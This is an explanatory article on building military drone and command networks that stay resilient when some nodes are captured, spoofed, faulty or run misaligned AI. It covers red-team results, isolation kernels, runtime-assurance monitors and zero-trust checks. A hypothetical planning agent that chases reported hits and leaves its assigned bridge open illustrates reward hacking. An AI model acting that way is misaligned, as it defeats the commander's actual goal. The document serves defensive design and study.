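# Command and network design for military systems whose nodes may be untrustworthy

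## How does a node in a military network become untrustworthy?

A military network is a set of nodes (machines, programs and people) that pass reports and orders to one another. Armed forces once built these networks mainly from radios with a trained person at each end. They now also connect drones, vehicles, sensors, command software and AI agents, often using commercial parts. Any node may come under enemy control, break down, or run software that does something its commander never intended, while the other nodes keep acting on its messages. Designers try to keep one such node from defeating or misdirecting the whole force. Their work draws on computer security, the theory of fault-tolerant computing and older military ideas about who may give which orders.

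Commanders now expect enemies to attack the network as well as the troops. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned in September 2026 that American formations will be "jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time", as Harper reported in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* (2026).

### An example force

This section uses a small force of seventeen nodes as an example. A node is any member of the network that senses, decides, relays or acts, including a person at a terminal.

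- The commander works at a terminal in a command post.
- Ground station A flies drones 1 to 6, and ground station B flies drones 7 to 12. Every drone carries a camera, and four of the twelve also carry a warhead.
- A relay, which is a radio on a hilltop mast, carries messages between the command post and the two stations.
- A planning agent, which is an AI program, reads the incoming reports and proposes routes and targets to the commander.

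Their mission is to watch a bridge and stop enemy vehicles from crossing it. Command and control is the military term for how a commander directs a force like this. Reports travel up from the drones through the stations to the command post, and orders travel back down.

An untrustworthy node is one whose messages or actions the others cannot rely on, whatever the cause. Engineers sort the resulting failures by how they look from outside. In a crash fault, a node stops working or falls silent, as when drone 7's battery dies and station B receives nothing more from it. In a Byzantine fault, a node may do anything at all, including sending different false messages to different nodes. Drone 7 might report an empty bridge to station B and a column of tanks to drone 8. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. *Robust Multiagent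 Reinforcement Learning for UAV Systems* (2023), a simulation study of drone teams, defines a Byzantine drone as one that acts arbitrarily and departs from the agreed protocol. This can happen without an enemy, for example when a failing memory chip makes a drone send different positions to two neighbours.

Two more terms describe why a node is untrustworthy. A compromised node is partly or wholly under an adversary's control. A misaligned node runs an AI model that pursues a goal other than the one its commander intends, even though no adversary controls it. The cause cannot always be identified from the node's behavior. For example, an enemy who has compromised drone 7 may switch it off, which produces an ordinary crash fault.

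### What a signature and a key do

Most of the defences in this field depend on keys, which are long numbers stored in a node. Keys are used to sign messages and to encrypt them, which means scrambling them so that only the holder of the right key can read them. In the most common scheme, each node has two related keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the node uses the message and its private key to calculate a short string called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if somebody has altered even one character, and nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes. A valid signature therefore shows that the message came from something that held the private key and that nobody changed it in transit. It does not show that the message is true,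 or that the key is still held by someone authorised to use it.

Many drones lack even this. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) points out that many commercial models take their commands over MAVLink, a widely used message format that has no encryption and no check on who is sending. If the example force used MAVLink without added protection, an enemy with a suitable transmitter could order drone 7 to land without breaking into anything.

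### Capture and false signals

The simplest way for an enemy to compromise a node is to capture it. A drone that comes down behind enemy lines still contains its keys, stored orders and logs. Rebolo and colleagues, who designed a command system for the Portuguese Army's unmanned vehicles, assume that a captor can extract all of these. A captured ground station is much worse than a captured drone. Good military radios encrypt their traffic and resist interception, but they do this for anyone at the controls. If enemy soldiers overrun station B, they can use its radio to send orders to six drones, just as the crew did.

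A node can also go wrong in friendly hands if someone feeds its sensors false input. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of very faint signals. A jammer drowns out those signals, and the receiver reports that it has no position. A spoofer transmits stronger imitations, and the receiver reports a wrong position with no sign of error. The drone's software is intact, its key is safe and its signature is valid. To station B, jamming resembles a crash fault and spoofing a Byzantine one.

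The loss of an American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, is good evidence that an enemy can obtain a nearly whole military drone to take apart, but weak evidence that anyone has spoofed one into landing. In December 2011 Iran showed the aircraft on television, largely in one piece. President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for its return, so the capture is beyond dispute, but accounts of how the drone came down differ. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that specialists had jammed its control link and then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no public flight data show which account is right.

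In Ukraine, both armies routinely recover each other's fallen drones, and jamming is so heavy that designers have started to do without GPS. Caine described small attack drones there that use computer vision to keep flying at a target after losing the satellite signal or the control link. Relying on a camera instead of GPS removes one source of false input, but the camera can also be fooled, for instance by decoys.

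### Hacking and the Predator video

Hacking a node, in the strict sense, means getting it to run an outsider's commands. *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) reported the best-known American case, in which militants in Iraq captured live video from Predator drones but did not take control of the drones. They used off-the-shelf programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost as little as $25.95, and these were enough because the communications link was unprotected.

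The Pentagon acknowledged that militants in Iraq had intercepted video from Predator drones. A senior defence official, speaking anonymously, said there was no evidence that they had jammed the aircraft or taken control of them, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* reasonably objected to the word "hack" for this reason. The Predators kept sending accurate video and responding to their pilots, but the Americans lost secrecy, which matters because a militant who can see what the drone sees can work out which building is under watch.

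Accounts differ on how long the Pentagon had known about the problem and how well it had dealt with it. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) cited a report that senior officers had dismissed the risk in 2004. An unnamed official in *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) called it an old issue that had been "taken care of". A day later, *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a post on a Columbia University computer science site, pointed to press reports that the Pentagon had known for at least ten years and that most American warplanes had the same weakness. The post guessed that the causes were the difficulty of encrypting video when engineers designed the Predator, the cost, and key management, which is the work of getting the right secret numbers into every aircraft and receiver and changing them on time. Key management is still a problem.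 In the example force, somebody has to load keys into seventeen nodes, and the enemy may recover the keys from any drone that comes down.

### Flaws from the factory, and plain breakdown

A node can be untrustworthy before it enters service. A supplier may ship a part with an accidental flaw, or an enemy may tamper with equipment in the supply chain. In February 2025, during the Ukraine war, Russian media reported that donated video goggles for drone pilots contained hidden explosives that went off when Russian soldiers switched them on. These accounts come from the Russian side, and it remains unclear how many sets were rigged and who planted the explosives. A software implant would be harder to find than an explosive because the equipment would keep working.

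The public evidence on American systems mostly shows how little anyone has checked them. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), gives an example. The US Air Force is replacing the software in its air operations centres, the headquarters from which it runs air campaigns, and is fielding the new version, Block 20, piece by piece. DOT&E had asked in three earlier annual reports for a cyber test of the supply chain that produces this software. The Air Force did not run one in fiscal 2025, so outsiders have no grounds for judging whether the supply chain is compromised.

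Plain malfunction probably accounts for more bad nodes than enemy action does, though nobody publishes a count. In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests of unmanned boats. Off California, one boat stalled, and while officials were working on the software fault, a second boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the water. The collision is on video, but the explanation came from an unnamed source, who blamed software failure and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The collision involved both fault types. The first boat had something close to a crash fault, while the second kept moving when it should have stopped, which a network designed only for silent failures could not have handled.

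Reliability figures suggest that such trouble is common. DOT&E judged 3 of 13 systems "operationally suitable" in fiscal 2025, compared with 77 of 159 over the previous nine years. Suitability covers safety and training as well as reliability and availability, so these figures are not pure failure rates, and 13 systems is a small sample. Still, at least one of the twelve drones will probably not work on the day.

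### Nodes with every right to be there

Some untrustworthy nodes break no access rules. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, sets out the Pentagon's three categories of attacker. A remote user has neither authorisation nor physical access. A near-sider has physical access but no authorisation, like a visitor touring a warship. An insider has both a password and physical access. In one test, a weapon system kept out remote users satisfactorily but failed against near-siders and insiders.

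The network cannot distinguish an outsider with a stolen password from the password's owner. GAO gives a civilian example from 2014, when attackers logged into the US Office of Personnel Management with a contractor's credentials, stayed for at least 14 months and took background-check files on 21 million people. In the example force, the equivalent is a crew member at station A who has changed sides, or somebody who has that crew member's login. Every order either of them sends from that terminal carries a valid signature. *Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for UAV Systems* points out that further authentication does not help against Byzantine attacks on drone systems, because the attacks come from nodes that the system has already authenticated. In that study's simulations, a conventional learning method for drone teams failed to settle on a working strategy under such an attack.

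A misaligned AI model is the newest reason a node may be untrustworthy. Suppose the commander tells the planning agent to stop vehicles from crossing the bridge, but the agent's training has in effect rewarded it for the number of hits that drones report. It may propose sending all four armed drones after easy targets up the road, leaving the bridge open. The agent is running exactly the software its supplier delivered, its keys are in the right place, and there is no intruder to find. Unlike a treacherous crew member, a model can also be copied. If the two ground stations each ran a copy, both would probably err in the same direction at the same time. Engineers call the failure of several nodes from one shared cause a common-mode failure.

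### What testers found in American weapons

The cases so far are single incidents, and several rest on claims by anonymous officials or by governments with a stake in them. The 2018 GAO review is broader. GAO staff read cybersecurity test reports on selected weapon systems from 2012 to 2017, along with policies and earlier studies going back to 1991. They also interviewed officials from the military test organisations, the National Security Agency and nine major weapon programmes. They chose the nine to cover every service, not as a statistical sample. GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check a particular finding or tell whether the programme has since fixed the problem.

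Although the tests were limited, testers found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the systems under development that went through operational testing. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens live. A third made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. None of this took much skill. Several systems used commercial or open-source software whose default password nobody had changed, and testers found the passwords on the internet. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such timings mean little, since a real enemy could spend months attacking a system.

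The details matter for network design because they show how a defence can exist on paper and fail in use. One system gave each user only the permissions for that user's role, which is sound practice. But it sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's name and password in the traffic and log in with them. Another programme had fixed only one of the twenty weaknesses listed in an earlier assessment, which its staff blamed on contractor error, and the testers got in through the same weaknesses.

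Detection was no better. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another deliberately made its activity conspicuous and still went unnoticed. Some intrusion alarms worked, but one was always red, so operators had stopped looking at it. In another test, the team forced a system to reboot while it was in use, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. Unreliable equipment makes an intruder harder to notice. If drone 7 already drops off the network twice a day, operators at station B are unlikely to ask why it dropped off a third time.

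Many programme officials disagreed with this assessment. Some believed their systems were secure because they had installed the required controls, but they had no test results to support this. Others complained that testers had received design information that an enemy would lack. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that an enemy has more time and money than a test team, and that the extra information roughly compensates for this. Their argument is stronger, because the tests tended to imitate attackers of low to middling skill and usually lasted days or weeks; one team had only 41 hours. The tests also excluded counterfeit parts and, in one case, the contractor's own network, even though the weapon depended on it. The systems almost certainly had more weaknesses than were recorded.

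GAO warned that attackers can also get into weapons through radio and radar receivers, although some officials were reassured that weapons seldom connect directly to the internet. Weaknesses also take a long time to fix once they are found. One programme was supposed to install software fixes within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a fix could take months, because a faulty patch can do more harm in an aircraft than in an email server. Weapons therefore operate for long periods with weaknesses that their owners know about.

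All this describes the period before 2018, and the Pentagon has since changed its rules and tested more. GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found more cyber testing during development. But three of the five programmes whose documents it examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements, and a contractor is obliged to deliver only what the contract lists. GAO asked the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to write guidance on cybersecurity requirements in contracts, as the Air Force had already done. The Army did so in March 2022. Navy officials said in May 2026 that they expected to finish the Navy's guidance and address the Marine Corps' by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July 2026 letter to the Secretary of Defense, still lists the Navy guidance among the items that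 most need attention.

DOT&E's figures for fiscal 2025 are the best recent public evidence on whether the weapons themselves have improved, but they are thin. The office assessed 12 systems for survivability, the ability to keep working under attack of any kind. It rated 6 survivable, 4 not survivable and 2 partly survivable, and blamed the shortfalls mainly on cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, 40 out of 132 passed, or 30 percent. The 2025 rate is higher, but if the underlying rate were still 30 percent, a batch of 12 would do at least that well by chance about one time in eight. The mix of systems also differs from year to year.

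DOT&E may produce less evidence over the next few years. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts after an order from the Secretary of Defense in May 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

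### Three questions for a designer

Nobody can design against every possible bad node, so a designer has to decide how many nodes may be bad, what the bad ones can do, and which parts of the system to assume are sound. Security engineers call these written assumptions a threat model, and a claim that a network is "resilient" means little without one.

Suppose the designer of the example force plans for three bad drones out of twelve. That may be reasonable if the threat is capture, since the enemy has to bring down each drone separately. It makes no sense if the threat is a flaw in the factory software, because all twelve drones run the same software and an attacker who can take over one can take over the rest. The figure of three holds only if the drones fail independently, and a force that buys one model from one supplier loses much of that independence.

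Rebolo and colleagues answer the second and third questions explicitly for their Portuguese design. They assume an attacker who can record all radio traffic and insert, drop, reorder or delay messages. The attacker can capture almost any node in the field and use the stolen credentials, which are signed statements of what their holder may do. The attacker can also delay the notices that cancel those credentials, disturb the nodes' clocks, and exploit programming mistakes in the system. The only thing the attacker cannot do is break the standard mathematics behind signatures and keys. Rebolo and colleagues set no limit on the number of captured nodes and instead rely on limiting what each credential permits. In their example force, a captured station B could misuse its own six drones until its credential expired or the commander cancelled it, but it could not control the six that belong to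 A.

They assume that the office that issues identities stays offline and safe, that the senior commander's terminal is physically secure, and that the radio or network link keeps messages secret. They also assume that the nodes' clocks agree closely, because a receiver rejects any message whose time stamp falls outside a window of 400 milliseconds. This check stops an enemy from recording an order and replaying it later.

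Two items on that list, the synchronized clocks and the commander's terminal, deserve suspicion. The design assumes that the clocks stay close together, but also that an attacker can push them apart. Many military systems take their time from GPS, which an attacker can spoof. The commander's terminal signs every credential in the force, so an enemy who captures it, or an insider who uses it, can issue valid orders to all twelve drones, and the design would not treat those orders as an attack.

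## How can one machine be built to contain its own faults?

Drone 7 in the example force carries a camera, a radio and an autopilot. On a cheap drone, the software for all three may run on one computer under one copy of Linux, a general-purpose operating system. Camera software contains a lot of code from outside suppliers, and a flaw in any of it can let an attacker run programs on the drone. If little separates the programs, the attacker can then take over the autopilot and steal the signing keys. A designer who expects some part to fail therefore divides the machine so that an attacker who breaks into the camera software controls only the camera.

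### Dividing the computer

Every operating system has a kernel, the central program that controls which other programs may use which memory and devices. The kernel writes tables that translate the addresses a program uses into places in physical memory, and the processor uses these tables at every memory access. If the camera program's table has no entry for the autopilot's memory, the program cannot read or change that memory. Linux isolates programs this way, but its kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, including the drivers for radios and cameras, and one faulty driver can give an attacker control of the tables.

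A separation kernel is much smaller than a conventional kernel. It divides a computer into partitions and lets them communicate only through channels the designer has listed. Several military projects use seL4 as their separation kernel. It has about 10,000 lines of C code, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by its developers. Under seL4, each program holds capabilities, tokens that name an object and list what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores these tokens where no program can forge them. A program without a capability for the link to the motors cannot send anything over it.

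The small size of seL4 made formal verification practical, which means specifying precisely what a program should do and proving mathematically that the code does it, with a computer checking every step. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input. The developers proved that seL4's C code matches its specification. They also proved that, in a suitably configured system, no partition can gain rights beyond its configuration, or read or change another's data without permission. For one family of 32-bit Arm processors, they extended the proof to the compiled program, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

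Suppose drone 7 has two computers. The flight computer runs the motors, and the mission computer communicates with station B and handles the camera. On the mission computer, seL4 keeps Linux, the camera software and the Wi-Fi driver in one partition. A second partition holds the keys, checks the signature on each order and has the only channel to the flight computer. An attacker with full control of the Linux partition can send station B false pictures but cannot steal the keys or steer the drone.

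### HACMS

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested this layout on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Kathleen Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, describes three 18-month phases and two aircraft. Researchers developed their methods on a modified hobby quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

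DARPA hired professional penetration testers as a "red team" to attack both aircraft. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the testers compromised the original quadcopter in several ways and the original helicopter within an hour. They got into the helicopter through configuration and memory errors in other companies' components, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

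The engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer in steps. They first moved its 87,000 lines of software, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into partitions that could not interfere with one another. They then rewrote the critical parts in Ivory, a language that rules out many common memory errors, and left the camera on Linux. The quadcopter was rebuilt more thoroughly. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines were rewritten.

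The red team had unusually generous access to design meetings, documents, source code and compiled programs. DARPA gave its members six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter. When they failed, they received full administrator rights in the camera partition, as if they had already broken into it. They could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight, and they found no exploitable weakness in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

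In February 2017 the team repeated the attack in flight. Malware from an infected USB device tried to spread from the data-logging software, and rogue camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. DARPA later took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference, where nobody broke its defences, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers.

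This is strong evidence for isolation, because the attackers knew the design and started from inside. It is weaker evidence for DARPA's broader claim that with such proofs "someone cannot hack it". The red team's final report called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack". The proofs covered the kernel and some of the communication code, but the argument that this made the whole helicopter secure remained informal. They did not cover timing channels, which can leak one program's secrets to another through measurable delays in shared hardware. The helicopter's flight computer also kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs, because the hardware required it. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world.

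Two further exclusions matter more on a battlefield. Cofer and colleagues excluded jamming because nobody can stop an enemy from transmitting. They also assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, and saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over that user's identity. A drone built to the HACMS design would therefore still obey a captured station B.

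### What has followed

DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (June 2025) announced that the Air Force would use formal-methods tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. The project should take about 24 months, so its results are not due until 2027. Unlike the Little Bird rebuild, it uses tools that model existing code and check how it behaves, partly to shorten the 12 to 18 months of testing that a typical software upgrade can need. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* also describes smaller 18-month projects in which a red team would attack a system before and after engineers apply the tools. Comparing the results would show how much security each tool adds and at what cost.

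Most of the other work is at the prototype stage. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that Collins Aerospace ran its software for drone teams, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones, but only in a simulation connected to a real processor board. It normally needs several processor cores, which seL4 did not yet fully support, so two of its applications ran elsewhere in the simulator. This is close to the first step of the Little Bird project.

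The *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, from the kernel's annual conference, describe work on satellites, Army ground vehicles and the Throwbot 3, a small throwable reconnaissance robot. The ground-vehicle team had reached the proof-of-concept stage. Researchers had also extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors, which many newer machines use. They were still working on a proof that seL4 can block timing channels, as Sison explains in *Where are we with time protection?*

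### Valid commands that do harm

A partition that checks signatures will pass a properly signed order to open a parachute while the drone is climbing. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) lists several such commands in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used autopilot programs. PX4 lets an operator set the maximum pitch rate, the speed at which the nose may swing up or down, as high as 1,800 degrees per second. With certain other settings also high, a rate of 221 was enough to crash a drone. Each setting was within its permitted range and was dangerous only in combination with the others.

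Amorim and colleagues keep the HACMS layout but add a filter that tests each command against extra rules. For instance, it lets the parachute open only if the drone is high enough and not climbing. In simulation, they used seL4 to isolate the network software so that an intruder there could not bypass the filter. This setup raised the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds for ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds for PX4, which should be tolerable for most flying. The filter caught all three kinds of attack they tried, but they had written rules for those three. Such a filter can stop only attacks that somebody has anticipated, and it may also stop a skilled pilot from opening the parachute early to avoid a head-on crash.

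### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance applies a similar check to the vehicle's motion, whatever is steering it. The usual form, the Simplex architecture, combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, with a small verified monitor and a simple backup controller. The backup needs to be a different and simpler program. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that extra copies of the complex controller would share its design faults.

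The US Air Force already relies on a system of this kind, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its ground-collision system calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

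Suppose the commander gives drone 7 a geofence, a line on the map that it must not cross. The backup must check the drone's speed as well as its position, because a fast drone close to the line cannot stop in time. If the drone flies at speed v and brakes at a steady rate a, it needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop. The drone is recoverable, meaning that the backup can still keep it inside, only while its stopping distance is no more than its distance from the fence.

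The system repeats these steps many times a minute:

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as flying on towards the fence.
2. The monitor takes the drone's position and speed and calculates how much room it would need to stop if it carried out that action until the next check.
3. If there is enough room, the monitor passes the action to the motors unchanged.
4. If there is not, the monitor disconnects the complex controller, and the backup brakes as hard as it can and hovers.
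5. The complex controller gets the drone back only after a further condition holds, for example that the drone has stopped. Without this rule, the two controllers could keep swapping near the boundary.

The second step needs a safety margin. Suppose a drone is flying towards the fence at 20 metres per second, half a second can pass between a check and full braking, and a faulty controller spends that time accelerating towards the fence at 4 metres per second squared. The drone covers 10.5 metres and reaches 22 metres per second, from which it needs 60.5 metres to stop. If its position may also be wrong by 5 metres, the backup has to take over when the drone is 76 metres from the fence. That distance is 28.5 metres for a starting speed of 10 metres per second and 148.5 metres for 30. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so its backup would fly a safe circle and need room for the turn.

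This guarantee does not depend on what the complex controller contains, so it holds even if the neural network is hacked or misaligned, and a supplier can replace the network without re-verifying the monitor. However, an attacker must not be able to reach the monitor, so runtime assurance needs the isolation described earlier. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, combined runtime assurance with isolation on a single chip. They put the neural network in a Linux partition and the sensors, motors, monitor and backup in a protected one. The fallback worked on both of their test machines, a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

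The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. If a tailwind cuts drone 7's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 81 metres to stop from 22 metres per second, and it crosses the fence by some 15 metres even if its position reading is exact. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its Simplex system was safe in simulation, but a physical vehicle behaved in ways the model had left out, so the researchers had to add safety margins. The vehicle then stayed within its one-metre limit for sideways error.

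If its margins are too wide, a monitor intervenes too often and interferes with normal operation. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the F-16 system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and gave pilots an off switch. On a drone, the software that the monitor restrains must not be able to operate that switch.

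### What the monitor cannot judge

A monitor can test any condition that a designer can define using trusted measurements. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most existing monitors check the safety of the vehicle itself. The paper extends the check to whole commands, testing whether a self-driving car could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar monitor could check drone 7's battery and route.

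A monitor that checks a drone's movements cannot determine whether a truck belongs to the enemy. Suppose the planning agent sends an armed drone to attack a civilian truck inside the fence. The monitor approves every movement because the drone has plenty of room to stop, a full battery and a permitted route. A designer could add a list of places the drone may never strike, which would protect a hospital at a known position, but no formula in position and speed distinguishes a civilian truck from an army truck. A second image-recognition program could also check the target, but it would be about as hard to verify as the first.

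False measurements can also make the monitor fail. If a GPS spoofer shifts drone 7's apparent position 200 metres back from the fence, the monitor will let the drone cross even though its calculations are correct for the position it was given.

### Secure boot, attestation and tamper response

All these defences fail if an enemy replaces the kernel or the monitor with an altered copy. Secure boot is the usual protection. When the drone starts, a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip checks the signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the autopilot. Nothing checks the first program, so all the later checks depend on it. Engineers call this program and the hardware that protects it a root of trust.

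Attestation lets another node check remotely which programs the drone has started. As each program loads, the drone calculates its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. A security chip adds the hash to a running record that software cannot rewrite. Station B then sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the record, using a private key that never leaves the chip. Station B compares the signed record with the values for approved software. The random number prevents an impostor from replaying an old report.

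A captured drone needs a further defence, because the captor has time and tools. Tamper-response hardware surrounds the memory that holds the keys with sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires, and erases the keys if someone cuts or opens it. It usually needs battery power, and designers must make sure a hard landing does not set it off. The Throwbot team expects that an enemy may carry the robot off and dissect it. A separation kernel is little help then, because someone who removes a memory chip can read it without running the kernel. The data must already be encrypted, with the key in hardware that resists opening. Even then, a well-equipped laboratory may extract the key, so Rebolo and colleagues were prudent to assume that captors obtain everything on a drone.

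### An experiment with attestation and packet timing

In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) tested attestation together with a check on messages. They used one small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, not a fleet, and sent it 50 speed commands a second over Wi-Fi. Before the robot joined the network, a security chip attested its identity and software, which added 314 milliseconds to start-up.

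The researchers then attacked the robot over the network. Forged disconnection messages cut its link, and it veered off course. A flood of junk traffic raised the variation in packet delay from about half a millisecond to between 3 and 10 milliseconds, and the robot turned late and wide. In the most serious attack, an intruder placed a computer between the controller and the robot and replaced genuine speed commands with forged ones. The robot had passed attestation, but attestation covered only its start-up and the commands carried no signature, so it accepted the forgeries. Ordinary measures of delay and packet loss barely changed during this attack.

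To catch this intruder, the controller varied the gaps between its commands according to a hidden random pattern, called a watermark. The robot measured the gaps over five seconds and calculated their kurtosis, a statistic that depends on how many values lie far from the average. The controller drew the gaps from a bell curve, so their kurtosis should have been about 3. The intruder's computer took irregular amounts of time to alter each packet, which pushed the kurtosis below 2 or above 4.5. The detector recognised all 20 attacks and raised one false alarm in 20 clean trials.

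These results are promising, but the samples are small. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14 percent. If each clean trial was one five-second window, a false-alarm rate of one in 20 would mean a false alarm about every 100 seconds. The published formula also cannot match the timing pattern actually used. At 50 commands a second the normal gap is 20 milliseconds, and the random shifts have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds too, so about one gap in six would have to be negative. The shifts are also larger than the delays in the flood that disturbed the robot's steering, which would be a concern on a fast drone.

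Gonzales and colleagues chose timing over encryption to limit the load on the robot's small computer. Signed commands would have stopped these forgeries more directly. Neither method would help if the intruder controlled the sending computer.

### Approved software can still misbehave

Attestation can show that a drone started the approved software, but not that the software works properly. Amorim and colleagues describe a pilot who had trouble uploading a route and sent the drone a second mission. Partway through, the drone began to fly the first one again, because its software had kept waypoints that the pilot thought were gone. Nobody had attacked the drone or changed its code, so an attestation report would have matched the approved values.

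The same is true of drone 7 when its GPS receiver accepts a spoofer's signals, or when its approved image-recognition model mistakes a lorry for a tank. An attacker who exploits a flaw after start-up may also leave the record unchanged, because the chip recorded the programs as they loaded. And if all twelve drones in the example force run the same flawed release, stations A and B will receive twelve valid reports.

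## How does a zero-trust network check each order and each sender?

Attestation shows which programs a node has started, but Drone 7 still has to decide whether to obey an order that arrives by radio. That decision should depend on who sent the order and what the sender is allowed to do. Many networks skip this check and rely on perimeter defence, which puts firewalls and login pages at the edge and lets the machines inside exchange messages freely. An attacker who gets past the edge meets few further checks and can move from one machine to the next.

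Zero trust is a security design that checks every request and gives no extra trust to those from inside the network. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication 800-207. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026), a study of networks inside cars, still uses it as the reference and finds that later guides refine the model without changing it. John Kindervag coined the name while at the research firm Forrester, but the idea is older. Rose and colleagues trace it partly to "black core", a published Pentagon plan to protect individual transactions instead of the network's edge. Their guide is for civilian offices, and some of its assumptions fit a battlefield badly.

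### Decision points and enforcement points

A zero-trust network divides checking between two components. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and whatever it wants to reach, and opens or blocks the connection according to that decision. The decision can depend on the requester's identity, location and past behaviour, the state of its software, the time, and reports of current attacks.

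Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where passengers go through a security checkpoint and then mingle at the gates, where nobody checks them again. The gate area is an "implicit trust zone". An intruder can do less in a smaller zone, so designers try to put the enforcement point right next to the thing it protects.

In practice, the enforcement point, which allows or blocks each request, is often separate from the machine it protects. *Prezta* (2026), which deals with industrial machinery, describes a gateway that checks every request and a machine behind it that trusts whatever the gateway forwards. If station B were the gateway for drones 7 to 12, an enemy who captured it could send orders to all six without any further check. Each drone therefore needs its own enforcement point.

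### What a drone accepts by default

The first version of MAVLink had no way to check a sender, but version 2 added optional signing. According to MAVLink's specification, *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the sender calculates a 48-bit signature from the message, a timestamp and a 32-byte secret key that both ends hold. In the PX4 autopilot, signing is off unless the owner switches it on and loads a key, according to the manual's *MAVLink Message Signing*. Even with signing on, the autopilot accepts three kinds of message unsigned, including collision warnings.

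The US National Vulnerability Database listed this default as a flaw in March 2026. Its entry, *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 because anyone who can reach the MAVLink interface can send any message, including one that opens a command prompt on the autopilot. *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the defence industry among the affected sectors.

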